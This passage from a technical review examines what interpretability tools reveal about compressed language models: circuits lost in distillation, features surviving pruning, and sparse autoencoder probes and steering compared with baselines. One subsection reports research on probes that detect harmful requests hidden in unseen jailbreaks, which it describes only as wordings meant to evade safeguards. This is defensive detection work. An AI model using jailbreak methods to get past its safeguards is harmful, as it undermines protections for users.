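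The value of choosing a retrieval task can be estimated from a method that selects whole layers. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, give each layer a trained recurrent replacement and a gate α between 0 and 1:

layer output = α × attention output + (1 − α) × recurrent output

The method freezes all the weights and trains only the gates, with a loss that penalises differences from the original model and large values of α. The layers with the highest gates keep their attention. All the gates train together, so the choice reflects which layers can substitute for each other. On Qwen3-0.6B, gates trained on ordinary text chose better layers than two earlier methods that score layers one at a time. Training the gates on synthetic retrieval problems instead raised the score on long-context tests from 57.2 to 59.0 with one recurrent design and from 61.6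 to 64.7 with another. This gain came from knowing which ability to protect, and it required no explanation of how any head works.

### Smaller caches in ordinary transformers

Identifying retrieval heads can also save memory without changing the architecture. DuoAttention and RazorAttention, both from 2024, keep the full cache only for retrieval heads. The other heads, called streaming heads, keep only the attention sinks and the most recent tokens, as in StreamingLLM. RazorAttention finds retrieval heads with a test that repeats a sequence of tokens. DuoAttention learns a gate for each set of keys and values, much like Lan and colleagues' gates for layers. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) follows the same procedure, with the original model as the teacher and a streaming cache of the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens.

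According to *PRISM* (2026), DuoAttention classifies about 25% of heads as retrieval heads in models where every head has its own keys and values, and about 50% in models where heads share them. On long texts, this cuts the cache by a factor of at most four in the first case and two in the second. In *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) explain that sharing limits the reduction because a set of keys and values can shrink only if every head that uses it can work without the full text.

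Ghaddar and colleagues also provide the simple baseline that the conversion studies lack. They limited a share of the heads in four Qwen3 models to the latest 1,024 tokens, without retraining, and compared several ways of choosing those heads. These included RazorAttention's test and the Fisher score, a pruning score calculated from squared gradients. Their own method, BOSCH, tries out sets of heads and measures accuracy on retrieval problems to find a set that works, rather than scoring each head separately. The table gives accuracy at finding hidden facts, averaged over the four models. The intact models averaged 98%.

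| Choice | 25% of heads limited | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random whole layers | 68% | 27% | 14% | 12% |
| RazorAttention's test | 91% | 78% | 55% | 29% |
| Fisher score | 93% | 85% | 58% | 23% |
| BOSCH | 97% | 87% | 66% | 37% |

The gradient score did at least as well as the test designed to find retrieval heads, except when few heads kept access to the full text. The two methods chose similar heads. Direct search did better than both, including on a broader set of long-text tasks. The best set of heads also changed with its size, so no fixed list of retrieval heads is right for every number of heads. Between 26% and 30% of the heads that BOSCH limited at the 25% level were ones it did not limit at the 50% level.

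Most methods for shrinking caches are not based on an account of what heads do. *ResKV* (2026) describes eviction methods as scoring the cached tokens, keeping as many of the best as fit the budget, and dropping the rest. SnapKV is a common example. *LKV* (2026) uses DuoAttention and SnapKV as baselines for a newer method that learns how much cache each head needs and which tokens to keep. To run DuoAttention on Llama-3.1-8B, it uses the head types that DuoAttention's developers published. None existed for Qwen3-8B, so it estimates them from the model's attention on random text. The Qwen comparison therefore partly tests that estimate. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) compares DuoAttention's gates with a simple statistic, the similarity between successive queries, as ways of dividing a cache among layers. It averages the gates over each layer, so it does not test whether knowing the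 individual heads helps.

Plain eviction is not a strong baseline when a model writes long chains of reasoning. *Random Attention* (2026) tested three eviction rules on Qwen3-4B with the cache cut to about a quarter of its full size. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 93.9% with the full cache, 70.3% with SnapKV and about 81% with each of the other two rules. The paper compares such rules with random eviction, a control that head-level methods also need.

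## What compression leaves inside the smaller model

The hybrids in the last section show how an engineer can choose what to keep before compressing a model. Researchers have also examined models after compression to see what changed inside them. This work is diagnostic, so it can succeed without improving any model.

### Two tasks in GPT-2 and its student

DistilGPT-2 has 6 layers and 82 million weights, half the layers and two thirds of the weights of its teacher, GPT-2. Its developers initialized it with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, then trained it with logit distillation and ordinary next-token prediction.

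*What Survives Distillation?* tests the pair on two tasks whose circuits in GPT-2 were already known. In the recipient task, the model must predict the name of the person John gives the milk to. The circuit has 26 heads, ending with name-mover heads in layers 9 to 11 that copy the recipient's name to the end of the prompt. The Greater-Than task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Two early heads encode the starting year, and heads in layers 9 to 11 make the comparison.

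| Measure | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient task, accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Logit of the recipient minus logit of the giver | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Greater-Than, accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Greater-Than, probability on later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |
| Perplexity, simple stories | 11.5 | 17.6 |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia text | 33.0 | 49.3 |

Guessing between the two names would give 50% accuracy, so the student is systematically wrong on the recipient task. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the student tends to choose the name it has seen more often, which is the giver's because it appears twice.

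Perplexity rose by about half on both kinds of text, which indicated damage but did not show that one ability had nearly survived while the other had reversed. The accuracy scores in the table do show this, and they can be measured without looking inside the model. Hugging Face, which publishes DistilGPT-2, lists other changes that researchers found from behaviour alone. One of the studies it cites found greater gender disparities in DistilGPT-2 than in GPT-2, and another found less toxicity and bias in distilled versions of GPT-2. A study of circuits adds to these behavioural findings only if it explains why an ability was lost.

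*What Survives Distillation?* attributes the difference to depth. Of the 26 heads in the recipient circuit, 19 are in layers 6 to 11, which the student lacks, and no student head attends to the recipient as the name movers do. For Greater-Than, the paper reports that the student moved the comparison down to layer 4, where one head's attention has an average correlation of 0.945 with that of the teacher's comparison head in layer 9. It concludes that circuits survive when their essential steps fit within the student's depth. Two circuits are too few to establish this rule, especially since both extend to GPT-2's last layers.

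### Students that depend on fewer components

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied the same two models on number sequences. The model must supply the next number after a prompt such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The logit for the correct number exceeded the logit for the last number in the prompt by 6.1 in GPT-2 and by 3.8 in DistilGPT-2. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its average on scrambled prompts, and measured how much this difference shrank.

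| What the head does | Lead lost, GPT-2 | Lead lost, DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | 27.8% | no such head |
| Detects numbers | 33.2% | 87.7% |
| Moves the numbers to the last token | 41.6% | 72.8% |
| Finds the next number | 34.9% | 77.6% |

The student also seems to have merged components. In GPT-2, the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 work out the next number, and the student's MLP in layer 4 resembles both (cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69). GPT-2's MLP in layer 8 pushes the model towards repeating the last number. The student has no clear counterpart to it, which is an improvement for this task.

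A larger pair of models is the best example of a difference that a task score does not show. NVIDIA made Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B by removing 16 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then distilling. The student did slightly better than its teacher on number sequences, but it had eight heads and MLPs whose removal reduced the lead by at least 20%, while the teacher had only two.

Removing a single head or MLP reduced the lead by an average of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT-2. For the Llama pair, the averages were 0.8% and 2.2%. Some of this increase occurs because the students have fewer components. DistilGPT-2 has 78 heads and MLPs where GPT-2 has 156, and if half as many components share the same total loss, the average doubles. Component count therefore leaves a further doubling unexplained in the GPT-2 pair, but only an increase of about 30% in the Llama pair. Haskins and Adams expect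 students to cope worse with unusual inputs because they lack backup components. They tested this only by ablation, which switches off components in a way that an unusual input does not.

They also propose an alignment score, meant to help engineers choose between students that perform equally well. It pairs each teacher component with the most similar student component and averages

similarity × (1 − |teacher's influence − student's influence|)

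over the pairs. A component's influence is the damage its removal does, as a share of the largest such damage in the same model. DistilGPT-2 scored 0.95 on number sequences, which it can do, and 0.92 on the recipient task, which it cannot. The score stays high because it gives every pair equal weight, and most components matter little in either model. A pair with a similarity of 0.95 and influences of 0.02 and 0.01 adds 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94 to the average, whatever happens to the few components that do the work.

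### Inherited or relearnt?

The student probably inherited its comparison head from GPT-2 and kept it, although both papers describe the student's heads as the result of reorganisation during distillation. The student started with copies of GPT-2's layers, and the matches that Haskins and Adams found look very much like copies. Head 4 of GPT-2's layer 4 matches head 4 of the student's layer 2, head 11 of layer 7 matches head 11 of layer 3, and head 1 of layer 9 matches head 1 of layer 4. Each layer has 12 heads, so three unrelated matches would all keep their head numbers only once in 1,728 times.

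This also weakens the explanation based on depth. If GPT-2's layer 9 became the student's layer 4, the student began with copies of two of the five name movers and still cannot do the recipient task. Perhaps those heads need signals from earlier layers that the developers left out, or perhaps training changed what the heads do. Similarly, DistilGPT-2 may lack a head for repeated items only because the developers did not copy the layer that contains GPT-2's.

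The copying also creates a problem for one of the tests. *What Survives Distillation?* chose seven student heads to patch because their layer and head numbers match those of early heads in GPT-2's recipient circuit. But Haskins and Adams found the counterpart of one of those GPT-2 heads, head 11 of layer 4, in the student's layer 2, so some of the patched heads were probably the wrong ones.

Neither study examined the student after copying and before distillation. Doing so would have separated what it inherited from what it learnt. The merged MLP is better evidence that training changed the student. If it began as a copy of the layer 9 MLP, training made it at least as similar to the layer 10 MLP as to the layer 9 one.

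### Features after pruning

Pruning individual weights leaves every layer and head in place, so the original and pruned models can be compared in smaller units. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on three small models before and after pruning. An SAE represents each activation using a few features from a large set, and each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

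| Model and share of weights removed | Features surviving, magnitude | Features surviving, Wanda | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 20% | 73.2% | 83.9% | 64 | 94 | 286 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 52.1% | 66.9% | 64 | 333 | 822 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 21.3% | 79.4% | 410 | 2,359 | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 18 | 2,583 | 53 |

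Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning throughout, and 3.7 times as many in Gemma 2. In Gemma 3, however, it had much worse perplexity at every pruning level from 20% to 40%, despite preserving more features. An engineer therefore could not use feature survival to tell which pruned model works better. The paper's claim that Wanda consistently had better perplexity contradicts its own figures for Gemma 3.

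Surprisingly, rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones in Borobia and colleagues' experiments. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived but only 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. Survival fell strongly as frequency rose in 15 of 17 conditions. The researchers suggest that pruning is more likely to damage frequent features because they depend on weights that many features share.

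Rarely firing features may also appear to survive pruning because of how the SAEs were trained. Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 1% to 4% of their features, yet the SAEs for intact and pruned models shared up to 84%. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for the comparisons between intact and pruned models, so both SAEs probably started from the same random directions. A feature that seldom fires gets few updates in training, so it may stay close to its starting point in both SAEs and match even if it reflects little about either model. Repeating the comparisons with different seeds for the two SAEs would show how much of the result remains. Wanda's advantage over magnitude pruning is more reliable, because a shared starting point would help both methods.

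Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the features that survive best are the ones that most affect the model's output. They removed the 100 best-preserved and the 100 worst-preserved features one at a time and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. In the intact Gemma 3, the average KL divergence was 0.695 for the first group and 0.696 for the second, and the results for the other models were equally close. On this evidence, a feature that looks destroyed can have as much causal effect as one that looks untouched.

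The experiment may have been unable to detect a difference, though. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it, and in the intact models these reconstructions missed 36% to 41% of the variance. That error affects the output whichever feature they remove. Only 64 of the 9,216 features in the Gemma 3 SAE are active on any one token, so most trials probably removed an inactive feature and measured only the error. Subtracting the effect of a reconstruction with no feature removed would have corrected for this error.

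Researchers could keep using existing SAEs after pruning a model with Wanda, a finding that does not depend on matching features. An SAE that Google had published for Gemma 3 left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the intact model, 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights, and 7.7% after magnitude pruning removed half. But the Wanda-pruned model had a perplexity of about 34,000, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well in a model that no longer works.

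### Sparser weights without simpler circuits

Compression would also make models easier to diagnose if pruned models were easier to understand than the originals. There was some reason to expect this, because language models trained from the start with most weights fixed at zero have circuits with about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested the idea on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights and fine-tuned the result to recover accuracy. The control was the intact model with the same fine-tuning. For each of 100 classes, such as the American alligator, Zhang trained a mask to find a circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's own decisions about that class when every other node is set to its average value. The nodes are neurons, dimensions of the vectors,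 and parts of attention heads. Because a circuit can be smaller just by being less faithful to the model, Zhang trimmed the circuits until those for the same class were equally faithful across models.

On average, a circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes in the intact model and 15.8% in the fine-tuned Wanda models at both levels of pruning. In a separate comparison with the control, fine-tuning alone added 0.24 percentage points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Circuits in the pruned models had about 3 times fewer weights at the lighter level of pruning and 9 times fewer at the heavier one, but only because the whole model had fewer weights, and they were no smaller as a share of the weights that remained.

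The weights did become more modular, splitting more cleanly into groups with strong internal connections. Zhang's measure of this rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% and 1.03 at 90%. More modular weights are therefore poor evidence of a simpler computation. Zhang suggests that when a model is trained with few weights, its computation can form around them, whereas pruning only removes weights after a dense model's computation has formed. Training the same image model from scratch with sparse weights would test this.

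When most nodes are missing, normalization amplifies the others, which can make a small circuit appear to work by itself. Zhang limited this amplification, and the result depends on that limit. Without it, the pruned models' circuits were no longer measurably larger than the intact model's, and some looked smaller.

### How many features fit into a narrow student

Most of these diagnoses describe a model after compression. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) try to predict the damage beforehand from the width of the student's vectors. They start from superposition, the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions. Vectors of 1,024 numbers can point in at most 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, but in many more that are nearly perpendicular. Features represented by nearly perpendicular directions interfere slightly with one another,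 which does little harm as long as few are active at once.

Their capacity formula comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal that is mostly zeros from a small number of measurements. It follows in three steps:

1. Suppose that a teacher has F features and that each is inactive on a share α of the tokens. On average, K = (1 − α)F features are active.
2. Recovering F values of which only K are non-zero takes about K × ln(F/K) measurements. A vector of width d supplies d of them.
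3. Since F/K = 1/(1 − α), the features fit if d ≥ F × (1 − α) × ln(1/(1 − α)).

A student of width d can therefore hold at most d × g(α) features, where

g(α) = 1 / ((1 − α) × ln(1/(1 − α)))

The teacher's features need a critical width of F/g(α), and a narrower student has to lose some. If it keeps the most important ones, its loss cannot fall below

L*(d) = Σ importance × average squared activation

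with the sum running over the lost features. Sarkar and Deka call this the minimum-width theorem. It assumes that the hidden vector is the student's main bottleneck, and they acknowledge that they have not proved it for models with many layers.

The teacher was Pythia-410M, whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions. An SAE trained on its layer 12 yielded 28,665 features, of which 218.3 were active on an average token. This gives α = 1 − 218.3/28,665 = 0.9924 and g = 1/(0.00762 × 4.88), or about 26.9 features per dimension. The critical width is 28,665/26.9, or about 1,065. A student of width 128 can hold 3,446 features, so it must lose the other 25,219, or 88% of the total.

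By this calculation, even the teacher is too narrow, because a width of 1,024 holds 27,568 features, 1,097 fewer than the SAE found. Sarkar and Deka take this as a sign of superposition in the teacher, but g already allows for superposition. Either some of the SAE's features are not separate features of the model, or the formula underestimates capacity. The count also depends on the SAE's size. It had 32,768 slots, and a larger one might well have found more features. Results in compressed sensing also usually hold only up to a constant factor, which the formula sets to one, and a factor of two would double the critical width.

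### Predicted and measured losses

Sarkar and Deka distilled Pythia-410M into five students of different widths, all with the teacher's 24 layers. The formula's predictions are in units of feature importance and the measured losses are in nats of KL divergence per token, so they fitted a line between the two:

measured loss = 8.97 × predicted loss + 0.623

They also fitted a power law that uses only the width and no SAE data:

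measured loss = 11.6 × d^(−0.47) + 0.13

The last two columns of the table give what each fit implies.

| Width | Features kept | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Line through the SAE predictions | Power law in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
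| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The line explains 99.3% of the variance (R² = 0.993) and the power law 99.8%. The power law has three adjustable parameters and the line has two, so its slightly closer fit to five points does not make it the better theory. But the five points cannot confirm the SAE account either, because a curve that makes no reference to features fits them equally well. Without its constant, the SAE prediction fits worse than guessing the average loss every time (R² = −1.98).

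The two fits predict different losses for wider students. At a width of 2,048, a student should keep every feature, so the linear fit predicts a loss of 0.62, while the power law predicts 0.45. Training one such student would help decide between the fits.

The constant needs explaining, because the student of width 1,024 has the same design as its teacher and could in principle copy it exactly, for a loss of zero. Sarkar and Deka attribute the student's loss of 0.59 to the architecture. Unfinished training seems more likely, because the students were trained on only about half a billion tokens, and 10,000 more steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8%. If training was unfinished, the measured losses are above the lowest the students could reach, so they do not directly test a theorem about that minimum.

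Sarkar and Deka had first tested the formula on 48 configurations of a tiny network whose true features are known. Predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.93. The abstract reports a median accuracy above 93%, but the text gives 93.9% as the mean absolute percentage error, which would mean that predictions were off by an average of 93.9% of the measured loss. A few very small losses could inflate the mean error while leaving the median accuracy high, though the paper does not offer this explanation. Sarkar and Deka also report that the formula overestimates the losses, which a true lower bound cannot do.

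Even in the student of width 128, linear probes detected French, legal text and four other broad properties about as well as in the teacher, with an average change of 1.3 percentage points. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the student lost thousands of fine distinctions and kept the broad ones. That is plausible, but they did not check whether the features that the theorem predicts are lost are missing from the student.

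### From diagnosis to repair

None of these diagnoses has yet led to a better compressed model. Haskins and Adams propose adding their alignment score to the training loss, and *What Survives Distillation?* proposes losses that protect circuits, but neither tests its proposal. Circuit Distillation does train students with a loss of this kind, but it started from the teacher's known circuits, not from a finding about what distillation destroys. Sarkar and Deka offer their formula as a way to choose a student's width, but an engineer could do that without an SAE by training a few small students and extrapolating.

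Zhang comes closest to repairing a compressed model. In a separate experiment, Zhang removed 70% of the image model's weights without fine-tuning, then restored a few per cent of the weights, chosen for one class at a time. Accuracy on American alligators had fallen from 92% to 48%, and it returned to 92% when Zhang restored the pruned weights inside the intact model's alligator circuit. Across all 100 classes, restoring a class's own circuit recovered 93% of the log-probability that the class had lost to Wanda pruning. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes recovered at most 42%.

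Zhang also compared the circuits with five simple baselines, a Wanda score and four gradient scores, all calculated from images of the same class. The best baseline undid 65% of the damage, while the class's own circuit undid 95% with the same number of weights. This is stronger evidence than most studies of circuit-based pruning provide, because the comparison used equal budgets, random controls and baselines that use class data. It shows that the circuits contain weights that the classes depend on and that simple scores partly miss.

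Restoring a class's circuit is not yet a practical way to compress a model. Each restoration helps only one of the model's 1,000 classes, and finding the circuit takes 45 passes through that class's training images. Ordinary fine-tuning also repairs much of the damage to all the classes at once. After two passes through the training data, the model with 70% of its weights removed reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for the intact model after the same fine-tuning. With 90% removed, the pruned model reached only 61.5%, which leaves more accuracy for a better choice of weights to recover. Nobody has yet protected the circuits before pruning to that level, kept the total number of weights fixed, and compared the models after fine-tuning.

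## Sparse autoencoders compared with linear probes and prompting

Borobia and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to describe what pruning does to a model. Other researchers have tried using SAEs to detect whether a text involves a given concept and to steer a model's output towards one. Steering resembles editing because it changes what a model says without full retraining, though neither task is compression. Both tasks have strong, simple baselines, so they test whether SAE features are useful for more than description.

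### Features and probes

An SAE computes feature values z from an activation x, then uses them to build a reconstruction x̂:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The function f sets negative or small values to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ |zᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes feature values towards zero. Some SAEs penalise the number of active features instead, or keep only the K largest values. Training needs no labels. To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate it most and ask it what those texts have in common.

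A linear probe starts from the concept. It needs texts with labels, y = 1 if the concept is present and y = 0 if not, and learns a single weight vector w:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training minimises the average of −y × log(p) − (1 − y) × log(1 − p), which is ordinary logistic regression. An SAE probe is trained the same way, but with a few feature values in place of x. These are typically the features whose average values differ most between the two groups of texts.

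An ordinary probe has thousands of weights. With 20 training examples, many settings of those weights fit perfectly, and some of them rely on chance patterns in the sample. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe limited to a few of them can fit fewer chance patterns. Researchers therefore expected SAE probes to do better when labels are few or wrong, or when the test texts differ from the training texts.

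### The sparse-probing study

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this expectation on 113 yes/no datasets. One asks whether a headline appeared on the front page, another whether one statement follows from another. The probes read the last token's activation in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and the main tests were repeated on Llama-3.1-8B. The study covered four hard conditions:

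- Scarce data: as few as 2 training examples, rising to 1,024.
- Class imbalance: between 5% and 95% of examples are positive.
- Label noise: up to half of the training labels are flipped at random.
- Covariate shift: the test texts differ from the training texts, for example because they are in another language or name cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

The baselines were five methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

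Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether an engineer who already has the five baselines gains anything from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, the engineer picks the method with the best AUC on validation data and then uses it on test data. If an SAE probe beats the best baseline by 0.91 to 0.90 on validation data but loses to it by 0.88 to 0.89 on test data, adding SAE probes lowers the engineer's test AUC by 0.01.

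With plentiful, balanced data, an engineer choosing probes by their validation performance would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUC fell slightly. With scarce or imbalanced data, the engineer would have picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but average test AUC did not improve. Selection on validation data makes little sense when the labels are noisy or the test texts differ from the validation texts, so for those two conditions Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both.

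A feature can fail under covariate shift if it is narrower than its label suggests. One feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look successful. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's maximum over all tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but their baselines still used only the last token. Once they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%.

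### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025 on a practical task, detecting requests for harmful help. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The test set also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

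An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it well but did clearly worse on the new prompts. This was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of x, AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and that an SAE may represent misleading patterns as neatly as real ones. In that case, a small set of features would be no safer than a full activation. Because the baseline already scored 0.999, the task could not have shown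 an advantage for SAEs, but it did show a disadvantage.

The team decided to lower the priority of fundamental SAE research but keep SAEs as one tool among others. It based the decision partly on other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge, and said its own probing results would not have been enough.

### Steering

The best-known of those other results is from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. To steer a model, an engineer adds a multiple of a direction w to its activations h while it writes:

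new h = h + α × w

A steering direction can be an SAE feature, a probe's weight vector, or a difference in means (the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it). AxBench compares these with fine-tuning and with asking for the concept in the prompt. It uses 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features, and two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single zero makes it zero. AxBench also measures concept detection by AUC.

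| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, below the SAE. So a direction that detects a concept does not always produce it when used for steering, much as causal tracing did not show where to edit a fact. In the two SAE rows, choosing features with labelled texts did not improve steering, but it brought detection close to the other methods, so much of the SAE's poor detection score came from bad feature labels.

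### What later methods changed

Testing few layers and few SAEs could be unfair to SAEs, because a concept may be clearer at another layer or in an SAE of another size. This objection has some force against Kantamneni and colleagues, who chose layer 20 because their baselines worked best there. But they screened SAEs of many sizes at that layer and used three, with up to a million features. They also tried eight SAE designs on a smaller model, where newer designs did only slightly better than older ones and the trend was not statistically significant. In AxBench, SAE features steered worse than difference in means at all four layers tested.

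The choice of feature was a more serious weakness. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make the model write certain words. The two properties rarely occur together, and labels based on what activates a feature are little help in predicting its effects. They test a feature by amplifying it while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and checking whether the words associated with the feature become more likely. The table lists their results with other scores for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, including the best score reported in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026).

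| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 |
| SAE, only features that pass their test | 0.546 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 |
| Prompting | 1.075 |
| A-PSR (Heyman and Vandeputte) | 1.120 |

The rerun alone accounts for more than a quarter of the SAE's improvement. The filtered score also averages only the features that passed, while the other methods' scores cover every concept. Some of the remaining gain may therefore come from leaving out hard cases.

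Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched features to Stack Exchange tags, such as "baseball", and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several of the 11 forums, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score. However, LoRA was not retested on these tags, and prompting also scored higher with them than with AxBench's labels, which suggests that the tags are easier concepts. Prompting still scored higher than SAE steering, and the method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) argues that picking the top-scoring features is a poor rule, and adds similar features to the steering direction.

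A-PSR, the method that overtook prompting, does not use an SAE. Heyman and Vandeputte compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt, and found that the prompt changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Most earlier methods steered with the same strength at every token. A-PSR instead learns a direction for each layer and a strength for each token, and is trained to reproduce the prompt's effect. The same training with one constant strength scored lower, at 1.053, so observing the model's activations did lead to better steering.

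The lead over prompting is small, however, and AxBench does not measure damage to other abilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including A-PSR and both of AxBench's SAE methods, and also measured knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness. No method that changes activations expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline without causing more side effects.

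### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026, first circulated in June 2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that their implications are limited. In probing and steering, someone names the concept beforehand. The paper argues that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because an SAE supplies a long list of candidates. Mistakes also matter less in that case, because once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can check that concept directly on the data without relying on the feature.

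Their main example is a method that Movva and others developed to find out what makes people click on headlines. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picks the features that predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts, prompting a language model, or the same procedure without the SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model writes a couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active as soon as the first line ended, which suggested that the model chooses its rhyme before writing the second line, and interventions confirmed this.

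Peng and colleagues attribute the poor probing results to the fact that an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation. This explains the results with plentiful data but not those with scarce data, where a probe with less information could still have generalised better. They also drew the distinction after most of the results were known, so the fact that it fits them is only weak support. The headline study is better evidence because it compared the SAE with plain methods on a discovery task.

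In DeepMind's study, Smith and colleagues looked for SAE features that separated harmful from harmless prompts and found that one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A linear probe could have scored well by exploiting this difference, and nobody could have seen that from its single weight vector. The team doubts that it would have noticed the flaw in the data using linear probes alone. It corrected the data before the final comparison, so the SAE may have contributed to the linear probe's success on new jailbreaks.

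Simpler methods can sometimes find such flaws in datasets too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that, in a dataset for telling AI-written from human text, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. When they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most to punctuation. They used another feature to find sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical in CoLA, a standard dataset, and logistic regression found such sentences too. The feature was much more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than logistic regression, which had learnt from the wrong labels. The two were about equally accurate over the whole test set, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

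In a later post on the study, Kantamneni and Engels say their simple check might fail if the flaw were only the second or third strongest signal, because a probe combines all its signals into one score. They also found the work much easier with SAEs, because public tools already list what each feature responds to. They suggest that SAEs might do better on a benchmark with many such tasks and little time for them.

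## Why a sound explanation may not improve an intervention

The sparse autoencoders in the last section often identified something real in a model but still performed worse than a probe or a prompt. Causal tracing had a similar record in editing, as did most circuit scores in pruning. Some of the reasons are limitations of the tools, but others come from how neural networks work and would remain however good the tools became.

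### Other components take over

Networks often have several ways to compute the same answer. When a researcher removes one component, others may take over, as the backup heads did. McGrath and colleagues called this the hydra effect in 2023.

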